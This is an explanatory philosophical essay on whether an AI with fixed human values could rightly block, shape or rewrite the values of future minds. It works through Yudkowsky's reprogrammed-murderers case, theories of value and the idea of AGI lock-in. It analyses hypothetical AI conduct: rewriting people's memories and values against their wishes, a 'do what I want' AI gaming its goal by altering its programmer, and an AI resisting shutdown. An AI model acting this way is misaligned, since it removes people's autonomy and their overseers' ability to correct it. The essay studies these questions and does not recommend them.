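# Could an AI with Fixed Human Values Rightly Override or Erase the Values of Future Minds?

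## The question, the main case and the terms

Much research on AI safety aims to build systems that act on human values. But human values change, and a system that acted on one version of them for long enough would eventually face people, or minds running on computers, who cared about other things. The question is whether a powerful and well-meaning AI with a fixed set of human values could rightly act against the wishes of such minds, influence what they come to want, or alter their memories and beliefs until they conform. This question is related to older disputes about paternalism and about what one generation may decide for the next.

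### The reprogrammed murderers

The main test case comes from a blog discussion. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argued that the word "right" names a fixed question, so changing what people want does not change what is right. Tom McCabe, a commenter, agreed that an AI has clearly failed if it alters people until they want whatever already exists, such as diffuse clouds of hydrogen. He then described a case in which someone other than the AI had altered people. The "Dark Lords of the Matrix" had reprogrammed everyone to like murder, both as killer and as victim, and the AI had to decide what to do about it.

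McCabe listed three options for the AI. It could follow people's earlier preferences and reprogram them to hate murder again. It could follow the earlier preferences but leave the new desire to murder in place and stop the killings by force, even if that caused great emotional trauma. Or it could follow the new preferences and create large numbers of new humans so that more murders could happen.

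The victims' consent removes the most familiar reason for stopping a killer. The most familiar reason for deferring to people's wishes is that the wishes are their own, and the tampering weakens that reason. Under the last option, the AI would do more than stand aside, because it would create people for others to kill.

McCabe used the story to ask about a design that Yudkowsky (2004) had proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV). The AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. McCabe could not tell whether the AI would work out this standard once, from the people alive when it starts, or keep recalculating it as humanity changes. An AI that worked it out once, before the Dark Lords struck, would go on opposing murder. McCabe suspected that CEV would keep updating, in which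 case a reprogramming too deep for any argument to undo would lead to endless murder.

A commenter named Larry answered that he would like the AI to reprogram everyone back. Failing that, it could freeze them all indefinitely, or move their minds into a simulation where they would think they were happily murdering each other but nobody would die. He would not take the moral arguments of murder-lovers seriously. He saw morality as a messy, complicated part of human nature that has no special standing in physics or logic, but that people can still hold to.

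McCabe warned Larry against "a self-justifying memetic loop", a set of ideas that rules out every objection in advance. He asked whether Larry, had he been born in 1800 and just arrived by time travel, would have refused to hear modern arguments against slavery because nobody who sided with the slaves could have a moral argument worth hearing. Most people share the older values in the murder case and see the newer ones as corruption, but a visitor from 1800 who accepted slavery might see present-day values the same way.

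Larry agreed that one should not lightly call people irredeemably broken because they disagree, but he wrote that he would do so here, because if he knew anything about morality, he knew that murder is wrong. A convinced defender of slavery could have given the same reply about slavery. The two cases may differ in how people's values changed, since abolitionists used argument and the Dark Lords edited brains. Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction elsewhere in the comments under *Morality as Fixed Computation*. In his view, people make moral progress when their preferences change in a way that their existing values provide for, as when a moral argument persuades them. If an unwanted force changes their preferences, such as an AI reprogramming their brains, they have been harmed, and something other than "should" now directs their actions. Under this distinction the murder-lovers are victims,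 but that doesn't settle what the AI may do to them if they object to being cured.

Another commenter considered whether the AI might simply leave things alone. People die without intervention, the commenter argued, but nobody concludes that their deaths are right. If someone forces a man to take a pill that makes him want to kill, it hardly follows that others should help him do it. The commenter held that people have to judge an intervention by the morality they already have, just as the visitor from 1800 would have had to use the morality of 1800. In a follow-up essay two days later, *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky remarked how simple it would be to design a friendly AI if moral disagreement, error and progress did not exist.

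### Two milder cases

Murder is an extreme example, and the tampering makes it easy to discount the new wishes. Two further cases drop both features.

Suppose first that people some centuries from now come to prefer simulated lives to contact with the physical world. They work, make friends and raise children inside the simulation while machines look after their bodies. Nobody forced or tricked them. Each generation spent a little more time there than the last, until hardly anyone came out. Unlike the murderers in Larry's simulation, these people know they are in one. The AI's values include contact with the physical world for its own sake, so by those values these people have lost a great deal, though none of them is in pain or complains.

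In the other case, the descendants reject individual freedom after long reflection. For generations they study history, listen to the best defenders of freedom and run trial communities. They conclude that the group should decide each person's work, household and public opinions. The AI ranks individual freedom among its highest values. If it stops them, it overrules a choice they made with more care than most people give to their values, but if it lets them go ahead, their children will grow up without the freedom to choose differently.

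In the 2008 comments, the philosopher Toby Ord raised a puzzle that fits this second story well. A person may approve of moving to a second set of values and, once they hold it, approve of moving to a third, even though they would have rejected the third set under their original values. "Did two good changes make a bad change?" he asked. Yudkowsky answered that this is what progress looks like, and that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified at parts of modern civilization. That answer is harder to accept when descendants reason their way out of liberty, because every step may look sound to the people taking it and the result may still appall the people who began.

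### Values, future minds and lock-in

A mind's values are what it cares about for its own sake, also called its terminal values. They exclude factual beliefs and instrumental values, which are wants that serve only as means to something else. An exchange in the 2008 comments shows why the distinction between terminal and instrumental values matters. Yudkowsky had claimed that people do not welcome the idea of someone altering them to want something cheap. One commenter objected that people who study ascetic philosophies do something close to that, and asked whether anyone would turn down a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. The reply was that such people change only their instrumental values and leave their terminal values as they were. The same commenter admitted that this would be very hard, perhaps impossible, to test.

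Some apparent changes of value are therefore changes of belief. If the descendants gave up freedom because they wrongly thought that it causes wars, learning more accurate history might lead them to support it again without changing their values. Teaching them history would not have this effect if they already knew all the facts and simply no longer cared about freedom.

An AI has fixed values, as the term is used here, if it keeps applying one standard whatever anyone later wants. Future minds are people or digital minds that come to exist later, and present people after their values have changed. A digital mind runs on a computer. Engineers might design it from scratch, or it might be a whole-brain emulation, a software copy of a human brain.

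The murder-lovers count as future minds although they were alive before the Dark Lords arrived. They once held the values that the AI would defend, so the AI can at least claim to be restoring those values. It can't claim this about the descendants, who were born into the simulation and never held them.

Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values governs the future for a very long time and nobody can in practice change it. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence would make such states technically feasible. In its terms, a feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and much less afterwards. Before global value lock-in, powerful actors might end up with many different values, and afterwards all of them hold values from a much smaller range. Stability can have exceptions, as when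 an institution withstands every pressure for change except the decisions of certain people.

The values an AI could preserve need not be strange or cruel. The paper's examples include democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction and reverence for a particular religion. Lock-in does not strictly require an AI with fixed values, since the paper suggests that the world's values might settle by default under some conditions, including mature technology and human immortality. And an AI with fixed values does not lock them in if it is too weak to impose them or if people can still switch it off.

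### Blocking, shaping and rewriting

Overriding means acting on minds in any of the ways below, against what they want or would want. These ways differ in what they do to the mind.

Blocking means stopping a mind from acting on its values while leaving the values intact. An AI that took away the murder-lovers' weapons and kept them apart would be blocking them, and Larry's plan to freeze everyone is an extreme version. An AI can disappoint people without overriding anyone's values in the sense used here. One commenter imagined two countries of about 60 million people each, whose citizens want above all to defeat the other country in a war. Any AI would have to disappoint some of these people, whether or not its own values were fixed.

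Shaping means influencing which values new minds start with, or which minds come to exist. In the simulated-lives case, the AI might arrange every child's upbringing so that the next generation grows attached to forests and weather. It might also create only digital minds that would care about the physical world.

Rewriting means changing the values, memories or beliefs of a mind that already exists. For example, an AI would be rewriting the descendants if it erased their memory of the debates in which they turned against freedom, so that they woke up believing in freedom again.

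This last term needs a careful boundary, because ordinary conversation changes minds too. Yudkowsky pointed out in *Morality as Fixed Computation* that an AI forbidden to modify its programmer could not talk to the programmer. A commenter imagined a nearly godlike AI that starts by opening philosophy classes, where students find meaning in their lives and lose all desire to hurt others, and asked, "What's wrong with that?" Such classes change the values of existing minds, but they override the students only if the students do not want the change, or would not want it if they understood what the classes were doing to them.

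A verdict on one of these acts does not settle the others. Police and courts block people every day without claiming a right to rewrite their values, and a person under restraint can still object, persuade others and act once the restraint ends. A person whose values have been rewritten no longer has the values that led them to object. They might be content afterwards and approve of what the AI did, but because the AI would have produced that contentment, their approval would be poor evidence that it had acted rightly.

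Rewriting is not necessarily the graver act. Keeping the murder-lovers apart for life would leave them in lasting distress, whereas reversing the Dark Lords' work would end that distress and return them to values they once held. Shaping raises a separate difficulty, because there may be no mind yet whose wishes the AI could set aside, and because something always influences a new mind's starting values, as parents do now. Someone could consistently hold that the AI may restrain the murder-lovers but may not rewrite their values, and be undecided about what it may teach their children.

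### Could it, would it, and could it rightly?

Whether an AI could override future minds is a question about technology and power. *AGI and Lock-in* is mostly about this question and says little about how likely anyone is to use the technology. Whether an AI would override them depends on its goals and how it pursues them. One commenter addressed this second question in a reply to McCabe, saying that the AI would use the previous morality to select its actions and might or might not reverse the reprogramming, depending on what that morality contained.

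McCabe replied, "Do you mean would, or should?" He was asking what the AI should do, regardless of what a human-made AI was likely to do. He thought an AI that noticed a huge shift in human morality could scrap its moral system and start again from the new morality. He conceded that the old morality would determine the AI's very next action, but that left open which morality should guide the actions that directly affect people. If an AI stopped every murder because its makers designed it to, the design would explain its actions without justifying them. Conversely, a good moral case for restoring the murder-lovers would not guarantee that a real system could do it, or that it would stop there.

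Moral philosophy offers several ways of judging whether the AI could rightly override or erase the murder-lovers' values. A consequentialist compares the outcomes of the AI's possible acts, which requires a standard of good outcomes, and the AI and the murder-lovers disagree about that standard. A rights theorist asks whether people have claims, for instance over their bodies or memories, that the AI may not violate even to bring about something better. Someone concerned with autonomy asks whether people direct their lives by values that are their own. This is hard to settle for the murder-lovers, because their present values came from the Dark Lords and the correction would also come from outside.

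## What it means for an AI's values to be fixed

McCabe asked whether an AI would work out its standard once or keep recalculating it. The answer depends on what its makers fix. They could fix people's present moral opinions, such as that lying is usually wrong or that eating meat is acceptable. They could instead fix the question people are trying to answer when they form those opinions, perhaps how to keep people from harm and let them run their own lives. Or they could fix a procedure for answering that question, as CEV does.

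The difference matters when people hold opinions that are mistaken by their own standards. Suppose engineers in 1800 had built an AI from the values of slaveholders. If they had fixed the slaveholders' opinions, the AI would still defend slavery today. If they had fixed a question about human suffering, the AI might soon have rejected slavery, provided that the slaveholders had answered it badly because of false beliefs about the people they enslaved. But if the slaveholders' real question was how to stay rich and in charge, fixing it would have helped nobody else. A fixed procedure could also have led to abolition, depending on which arguments the engineers included and how slaveholders would have responded to them.

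### An AI told to "do what I want"

In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky worked through a design that seems to avoid fixing any values. A programmer tries to give an AI the principle "Do what I want", and succeeds well enough that the AI assigns the utilities below. A utility is a number that the AI tries to maximize.

| | 20 units of X exist | 30 units of Y exist |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer weakly desires X | +20 | |
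| Programmer strongly desires X | | |
| Programmer weakly desires Y | | |
| Programmer strongly desires Y | 0 | +60 |

If the programmer weakly desires X but 30 units of Y exist, the AI again gets 0. Yudkowsky gave no numbers for the other combinations, and his argument does not depend on them.

The programmer at first wants X only weakly, and X is hard to obtain. If the AI leaves the programmer alone and supplies 20 units of X, it scores 20. If it alters the programmer to want Y strongly and then makes 30 units of Y, it scores 60. Y can be anything durable and easy to make, and Yudkowsky suggested iron atoms. The AI therefore rewrites the programmer and makes a lot of iron. Afterwards the programmer strongly wants iron and has plenty of it, so the AI's calculations show no loss.

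Taking away the extra points for strong desires would not help. Suppose the AI gets 1 point for supplying whatever the programmer wants, however strongly they want it. If the programmer wants X, and the AI has a 90% chance of supplying X and a 99.9% chance of supplying iron, its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves the programmer alone and 0.999 if it makes them want iron instead. Its makers could ban particular ways of changing the programmer, but then it would have a reason to look for ways they had not thought of.

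Several commenters proposed a simpler repair, in which the AI serves the desires that the programmer had before the AI started running. One thought this so obvious that Yudkowsky should not have called the design unpatchable. The repair removes the incentive in his example, because the AI no longer gains anything by making the programmer love iron. Researchers on value learning have since studied this incentive formally.

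But suppose the programmer thinks it over, stops wanting X and asks for something else. The AI still scores outcomes only by X, so it has a reason to ignore the request and to resist being switched off. An AI that serves whatever people currently want has a motive to change those wants instead. One commenter expected the original programmer to want the AI to follow their later wishes too, as long as it had not tampered with them. That would help, but the AI would then need to know what counts as tampering.

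### The two calculators

Yudkowsky explained the flaw by comparing two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, an ordinary calculator is built to answer "What is 2 + 3?" If a faulty circuit makes it display 6, that answer is wrong. The other calculator is built to answer "What does this calculator output when you press 2, + and 3?" Whatever it displays is the correct answer to that question.

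The "do what I want" AI treats people like the calculator that cannot be wrong. By its standard, people should get whatever they want after the AI has changed them. Yudkowsky argued that people are more like the ordinary calculator, since they do not believe that deciding to do something makes it right. When they ask what they should do, they are asking something like what will save their friends from harm, how everyone can have more fun and how people can get more control over their own lives, among many other things. He used "right" to refer to this fixed question.

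Yudkowsky was replying to a summary by Ord, in which "I should do X" means that I would try to do X if I were fully informed. He rejected it because it defines "should" by what the speaker would do. On his own account, "I should do X" means that X answers the question, whatever the speaker would do.

Nobody can write the question down, which is a problem for an AI's makers. Yudkowsky imagined a calculator that is clever enough to build an AI but cannot inspect its own transistors. The calculator has to let the AI find the question by examining those transistors. If it rewards the AI for answering whatever the calculator asks, the AI can earn the reward by changing what the calculator asks.

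The question is also less rigid than "fixed" suggests. Yudkowsky allowed that moral arguments can change even what people count as a moral argument, as long as the changes develop from the same starting point. An AI built on such a question could therefore revise many of its moral opinions without abandoning its standard.

### When should the AI read the question?

Ord replied in the comments under *Morality as Fixed Computation* by asking where this question comes from. He wrote Q_P for the question of a person P, so that when P says "I should do X", P means that X answers Q_P. Suppose P's preferences change. If what P means by "should" changes with them, a former slaveholder who joins the abolitionists can't truthfully say "I used to be wrong", because he used to be talking about something else. If the meaning stays the same, P was wrong either before or after the change, and a further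 standard is needed to tell which.

Ord tested this with an imaginary woman called Mary, who values only her own pleasure. Certain arguments would lead her to value everyone's pleasure, and no other arguments would change her values after that. Ord asked whether Mary's question about what she should do concerns her own pleasure or everyone's. Yudkowsky answered that it includes both her present concern and the way she responds to moral arguments. Working out where those responses lead may well produce a concern for everyone's pleasure. He thought the ordinary word "should" refers to that result, which would make Mary mistaken now by a standard she already has.

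Ord also asked whether it matters if Mary strongly opposes any change to her values. Yudkowsky noted that some fundamentalists might say they value never changing. He thought that responding to factual arguments is always valid, but admitted that this was his own moral judgement. If an AI led Mary, despite her protests, towards the values she would reach through argument, it would be relying on a similar judgement, which she might not share.

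Yudkowsky treated Q_P as a starting state that includes rules for how it may change. The rules allow it to change when a person learns a fact, but not when the person is given a drug. By these rules, the Dark Lords gave people a new question.

Rules for subtler kinds of influence are hard to state. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky would distrust an AI that persuaded him only by telling him new facts. Yudkowsky agreed that he would not trust some AIs to tell him true facts, but said he would trust others to give him drugs. A superintelligent AI could search a huge number of argument sequences, and people's final values might depend on the order in which they heard the arguments. If the descendants who gave up freedom would have kept it had they heard its best defenders first, their original values may not settle whether giving it up was progress or a mistake.

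Yudkowsky also ruled out letting the improved person choose the rules that are meant to define that person. Such a definition is circular, so a program that followed it would either never finish or could return any answer. The AI's makers have to choose both a starting date and some rules for change, and later people can dispute either choice.

### Rigid and non-rigid theories of value

Philosophers have debated a question closely related to Ord's. In *Dispositional Theories of Value*, Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989) discussed theories that explain value by what people are disposed to favour under suitable conditions. In his contribution, reprinted as Lewis (1999), David Lewis defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions.

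*What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan 2021) explains the parts of this definition. To value something is to desire to desire it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't does not value smoking. The ideal conditions involve imagining the thing fully and accurately. "We" may cover many people or, at its narrowest, only the speaker.

On a simple reading, murder would become valuable if people came to value it. Lewis said his theory does not quite imply that different dispositions would have meant different values, but he conceded that "it comes too close for comfort".

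Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, set out two ways of reading such theories. Applied to wrongness and simplified to differences in time, they are:

- **Non-rigid:** an action done at time *t* is wrong if and only if people at *t* would disapprove of it under the specified conditions.
- **Rigid:** an action done at any time is wrong if and only if people at one chosen time *t*₀ would disapprove of it under the specified conditions.

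The two readings imply opposite conclusions about the murder case. If *t* falls after the Dark Lords' tampering, everyone approves of murder with a willing victim, so on the non-rigid reading it is not wrong. If everyone also approves of creating more people to kill, that is not wrong either. On the rigid reading, with *t*₀ set before the tampering, both remain wrong however many people come to approve of them.

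Vallentyne described a similar problem, in which a mutation or a change in the atmosphere leads people to approve of torture for fun. A non-rigid theory can reduce the problem by relying on how those people would respond if they were fully informed, rational and benevolent. This may not be enough in the murder case, because McCabe worried about a change that no argument could undo, and a benevolent murder-lover might think killing a willing victim is a kindness.

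Vallentyne's simple definition also requires everyone in the chosen group to disapprove. If the Dark Lords had altered only half of humanity, murder would be neither permissible nor impermissible under a non-rigid theory of this sort. He thought a few such gaps in a theory were acceptable, but not many.

He thought non-rigid theories were more promising for judging people from their own point of view. An AI could combine the two readings and hold that the murder-lovers act wrongly by its fixed standard but are sincere and perhaps blameless. This view might support restraining them without punishing them.

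Vallentyne's main claim was that rigid theories are really a form of objectivism. He compared moral words with "water". People might pick out water as the clear stuff in rivers, but the word refers to a substance with the chemical structure H₂O. If rivers later contained a different clear liquid, it would not be water. In the same way, a rigid theory uses people's disapproval at *t*₀ to pick out some feature of actions, such as causing pain. Actions with that feature remain wrong even if nobody disapproves of them any more.

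The comparison leaves open who gets to choose *t*₀. In one common kind of rigid theory, each speaker's own time and community set the standard. When people today say that murder is wrong, they refer to whatever they disapprove of, and when the murder-lovers say that it is fine, they refer to whatever the murder-lovers disapprove of. Both claims could be true. Vallentyne mentioned that a theory could avoid this by tying later uses of "wrong" to the dispositions of the people who first used the word. The murder-lovers would then be saying something false, but the truth of today's claims about what is wrong would also depend on the attitudes of distant ancestors.

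### What the main views offer an AI that wants to override people

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If they are right, the AI could be correct about murder while every living person is mistaken. But the AI's makers could also be mistaken, and fixing their opinions in the AI would preserve the error. So realism gives an AI more reason to keep looking for the truth than to protect the values it began with. The writer C. S. Lewis thought that without objective values, any rule over others becomes tyranny. But even if murder is objectively wrong, another moral truth may forbid the AI to rewrite the values of people who disagree.

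Rigid subjectivism is the view that the attitudes of one particular time or group determine what is right in all cases. An AI that applied such a standard would not have to reconsider whether murder is wrong each time public opinion changed. But people who love murder may see no reason to care about a standard drawn from someone else's attitudes.

The philosopher Philippa Foot, as Smith and colleagues recount, argued that moral judgements apply to people whatever they want, but that rules of etiquette do too. If you advise a man to catch the noon train because he wants to go home, you have to withdraw the advice if he stops wanting to go home. He can't make you withdraw the claim that he should not be cruel by replying that kindness serves none of his interests or desires. The AI can likewise maintain that people should not murder even after they have come to love murder. But someone who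 answers a third-person letter in the first person also breaks a rule of etiquette whether or not they care about etiquette, and nobody concludes that they are irrational. A murder-lover could agree that murder breaks the AI's rules and have no motive to obey them. Michael Smith, in his part of the symposium, argued that morality differs from etiquette in this respect, and that people who judge an act right either have some motive to do it or are irrational. But his claim covers only people who make the moral judgement themselves.

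Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to a standard, and that no standard is universal. This does not by itself require an AI to be tolerant, though people often take it as a reason for tolerance. The AI's standard may permit it to stop people who love murder from killing, while their standard forbids it to interfere, and a relativist can accept both claims. Relativism rules out only the AI's claim that its opponents have missed a universal truth.

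Commenters under *Morality as Fixed Computation* disagreed about whether Yudkowsky was a relativist. Allan Crossman thought Yudkowsky's position was close to relativism, but did not mean this as a criticism. Larry disagreed because he was willing to call an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips an abomination, and he expected a relativist to consider that judgement meaningless. Another commenter sided with Crossman and argued that people who hope for a greatly transformed future should want realism to be true, because without serious ethical guidance they would stay where they are.

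An AI that is unsure which of these views is correct can't average their verdicts, because relativism gives none until someone supplies a standard. It can still consider the consequences of being wrong. If it has only restrained the murder-lovers, it can release them and apologise, but if it has rewritten them, it may have removed the people most likely to show it the mistake. The AI has this reason for caution even under rigid subjectivism, because it may have misread the question that its makers could not write down. Smith and colleagues also leave room for the view that no moral judgement is true, in which case the AI would have neither a right to override anyone nor a duty to refrain.

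### The symmetry objection

The AI prefers a future governed by its own values to one governed by the murder-lovers' values, and the murder-lovers prefer the reverse. The people in the simulation and the descendants who gave up freedom also prefer futures governed by their own values. If the AI's preference for its own values entitles it to override the others, then the same kind of preference seems to entitle each of them to override the AI.

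Yudkowsky pictured morality as a "blob of a computation" that each person carries. Crossman wrote that whether an act is good according to one person's blob is a matter of fact, but that one blob could be more correct than another only by the standards in one of the blobs.

One reply is that two sides can support their views in the same way without being equally right. If a working calculator gives 5 for 2 + 3 and a faulty one gives 6, each will get the same answer when it runs its circuits again, but 6 is still wrong. Rerunning the circuits is a useless check because every calculator would pass it. In the same way, neither the AI nor the murder-lovers can learn whether their values are right by using those same values to judge them.

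This reply assumes that both sides are answering the same question. By Yudkowsky's account, the murder-lovers are answering a different one, which the Dark Lords gave them. In their case, the AI can reply instead that a lack of neutral ground does not oblige it to be neutral. The rule that all value systems deserve equal treatment is itself a moral rule that needs support, just as the AI's rules do, and the murder-lovers might not accept it either.

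Stopping the murder-lovers seems easier to justify than stopping the descendants, yet the murder-lovers may not be mistaken about the AI's question, since they are no longer asking it. The descendants reached their view through study and argument, so they may well be asking the same question as the AI and disagreeing about the answer. In that case one side is wrong, and it could be the AI. To override either group, the AI needs a better argument than that its own values favour doing so. It can point out that the Dark Lords put the desire to kill into the murder-lovers' heads, but it has no such argument against the descendants.

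### A fixed standard can include respect for other people's wishes

An AI's values can stay fixed and still lead it to leave people alone. Yudkowsky's list of things under "right" includes how people can get more control over their own lives. If "people" includes those not yet born, that is a reason not to override them, though the AI would have to weigh it against everything else on the list.

How much protection this gives depends on how the AI treats the value. Nolan discusses the philosopher Philip Pettit's distinction between promoting a value and honouring it. Promoting freedom means bringing about as much of it as possible. One way to honour freedom is to avoid violating it oneself, even if a violation would lead to more freedom overall. An AI that promoted freedom might force the descendants to keep their free institutions so that their children and grandchildren could enjoy them.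 An AI that honoured freedom in this way could argue with the descendants but would not force them.

In letters to Pettit from 1991, David Lewis treated keeping one's hands clean as one more value that a person can pursue. On that view, an AI's makers could include "that I do not coerce people" among its values and give it a weight. Nolan describes how such values could prevail in everyday cases but be outweighed when the stakes are high enough, as Lewis thought they should be when thousands or millions of innocent lives are at risk. Such an AI could let the people in the simulation live as they like and still prevent mass murder. Whether it would also stop murders with willing victims depends on the weights, which its makers would have to choose without knowing every case that might arise.

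The example of the programmer who ends up wanting iron shows why it matters whether an AI promotes or honours respect for people's wishes. An AI that promotes it by satisfying as many wishes as it can has a reason to give people wishes that are easy to satisfy. An AI that honours people's wishes would treat that change as a violation, however satisfied they were afterwards.

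## The case for overriding: preventing the loss of what matters

One argument for letting an AI override future minds is that their values might leave out most of what makes a future worth having. It has four premises:

1. People should judge possible futures by the values they now hold, or by a standard that those values are tracking.
2. If nobody guides how values change, much of what that standard counts as good will disappear.
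3. An AI could prevent this.
4. No moral constraint forbids the means that the AI would have to use.

If all four claims are true, the AI may override future minds whenever it has no other way to prevent the loss. A person can accept the first three and still think the AI must let the loss happen.

### Judging the future by present values

Moral realists take the standard in the first premise to be a moral truth, which people's values reflect more or less accurately. Others make no claim about moral truth and use what they care about as the standard.

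Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* defends judging the future by human values. He imagined an objector who would be happy for the galaxy to fill with agents nothing like humans, as long as they found their own goals interesting, and who thought it bigoted to ask for more. He replied that he would welcome such a galaxy too, but that wanting strange and varied minds to flourish is itself a human value, which an AI that cares only about making paperclips does not have. An objector who would be dismayed by a universe of paperclips with nobody in it is also judging by present values.

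In the comment thread *What is human morals and metamorals?*, one reader of the essay asked about minds closer to our own, those of the Kzinti, a fictional species whose ideal world has hierarchies and duels to the death alongside exploration and technology. The reader found Kzinti morality repugnant for humans but thought the Kzinti had a right to it, and asked whether human morality was in some deep sense better. Another commenter replied that it is better "in the sense that it is ours". This commenter argued that people do value respect for others' values, but that anyone who took that respect to its limit could not object to a sociopath who murders for joy.

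The reply explains why people can't avoid using some of their own values, but not which of those values an AI should apply. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right target for AI, and point out that some humans are sociopaths and sadists. The choice of values matters in the simulated-lives case. The people in the simulation have lost nothing if the standard counts only how well their lives go in their own eyes, but they have lost a great deal if it also counts contact with the physical world.

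### Would unguided change destroy most of what people value?

*Value is Fragile* mainly argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human values in detail, along with the standards people use to revise them. Yudkowsky thought that human values are complicated, and also that losing any one of several of them would ruin the future even if all the others survived.

A mind might have nearly every human value except the dislike of repetition, and spend the rest of time replaying one perfect experience. It might want the feelings that people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything real, and so feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. Or it might care about real discoveries but not about experience, and go on making discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy. Yudkowsky said he did not know whether this last case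 is possible, because consciousness still confused him.

He did not expect such a future to correct itself, because minds that had stopped caring about novelty would have no reason to start again. Yudkowsky considered human boredom a peculiarity of how people evolved, not a trait that every intelligent mind would share. He expected most efficient AIs to explore their options for a while and then repeat the best one they had found.

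In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, one commenter compared human values to the scoring function of the chess computer Deep Blue, which had 8,000 parts. Engineers who lost all 8,000 could build something that worked as well if they knew the aim was to win at chess. Perhaps human values are likewise replaceable details that serve a simpler goal. Another commenter answered that if Deep Blue had emotions and took joy in the 8,000 parts themselves, it would regard their loss as a disaster even if it kept winning.

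Another commenter agreed that relentlessly pursuing a slightly wrong goal would probably make the universe dull, but argued that this could happen only if one agent gained and kept an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. A world of many competing agents, the commenter thought, should turn out more complex.

Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) argued that competition could also destroy what people value. In one scenario, uploaded minds can hand over parts of their thinking to specialised software. Those that hand over more become more productive and multiply, until the economy consists of efficient programs and nobody is conscious. In another, the minds stay conscious but lose their leisure. Bostrom suggested that humour, art, dancing and sport may have lasted partly because they are hard-to-fake signs of a person's qualities. If future minds could check each other's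 abilities more easily, those who gave up these pastimes to work all the time might displace the rest. Either outcome could come about without anyone wanting it. Bostrom did not predict that either would happen, but he thought that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent them.

The milder test cases involve much smaller losses. The simulation resembles Yudkowsky's example of a mind that only feels it has helped a friend, but its inhabitants do have friends and raise children, because they share the simulation with other people. The descendants who gave up individual freedom still learn, love and argue. Yudkowsky included "freely choosing" in a list of things that would make a civilisation preferable to paperclips, so he might count their loss of freedom as serious. But he claimed only that some single losses would ruin the future, and he did not argue that losing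 freedom is one of them. An AI that relied on fragility to override the descendants would have to show that a society without liberty is about as empty as one without consciousness.

### Hanson's reply: descendants have always been different

The economist Robin Hanson commented under Yudkowsky's essay that he had read all the supporting posts and still disagreed. He asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky answered that evolution's path looks lucky because people judge it by the values it gave them.

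Hanson has also argued that human values have always changed, mostly for reasons other than good arguments. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz recounts an exchange in which Hanson described how foragers acquired the values of farmers. As people have grown richer, they have partly returned to forager values. They accept hierarchy and obedience at work but prefer democracy, travel and art at home. If values normally change this way, descendants do nothing especially wrong by caring about different things.

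In an essay from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructed how Hanson uses this point against people who worry about AI. These people fear future AIs far more than future humans because they expect AIs to kill people and to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson thinks they overestimate how much AIs will differ from present humans, since companies will design AIs to fill human roles and laws will restrain them, and underestimate how much future humans will differ. He concludes that the extra fear of AIs is a bias in favour of one's own group.

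In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) paraphrased Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares as arguing that even if we know how evolution or training produced a mind, we can predict little about what it will want in other settings. Evolution produced humans, and future humans will live in new settings, so the argument seems to apply to them too.

Carlsmith doubted that training AIs for human jobs would give them human values, or that laws would keep protecting people once AIs held most of the hard power. He took the claim about future humans more seriously, but thought it supported the opposite conclusion. If human values will drift until the future is worthless by present standards, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to control it more.

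Hanson asks whether people today aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't lock in Greek values for everyone. Carlsmith replies that nearly everyone is glad of the process that gave them their values, and that even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be. He proposes asking instead whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad that values changed. Perhaps Aristotle, after hearing the arguments against slavery, would agree that he had been wrong, in which case preventing abolition would have defeated his own aims. But Hanson can't use this answer, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with the change. If the Greeks would still be horrified after full reflection, their example gives people today no reason to welcome descendants whose values would horrify them.

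Carlsmith also objected to Hanson's talk of "brainwashing" future people. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips, and someone diverts it to a button that will create Bill, who has ordinary moral principles. Nobody has brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Even so, Carlsmith remained uneasy about controlling what future people value.

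Another answer is that the historical changes may have been shallower than they look. In an exchange Lantz recounts, Katja Grace told Hanson that she would not mind coming to enjoy some other food instead of broccoli, but would mind losing the deeper value behind that enjoyment. Foragers and farmers disagreed about obedience, but both had friends, jokes and conscious experiences. So the past is weak evidence about a change that removed any of these.

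Hanson's point is stronger on the question of whether anyone has been wronged. People who choose to live in a simulation do not rob or cheat their ancestors by wanting something different. The AI therefore can't defend stopping them as it would defend stopping a crime, and has to rely entirely on the size of the loss.

### Could an AI keep values in place for millions of years?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue a wide variety of values for at least millions of years. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. To do so, an institution would have to keep a record of its values, continue to act on them and survive.

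Written records leave out too much. Nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about dilemmas that new technology has created. But an institution could store a whole mind and consult it. It could use an emulation of a human brain, or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with its founders.

Computers store such a mind as digits, so they can copy it exactly. If a digit changes in one copy, software can compare several copies and restore the digit that most of them have. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error in a given digit, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is about three in a million. With five copies, the chance that at least three are wrong is about one in a hundred million. The same method protects calculations. The extra hardware needed grows only with the logarithm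 of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion roughly doubles it. Errors would not be independent if a meteor hit a data centre that held all the copies, so the institution would keep copies all over the world.

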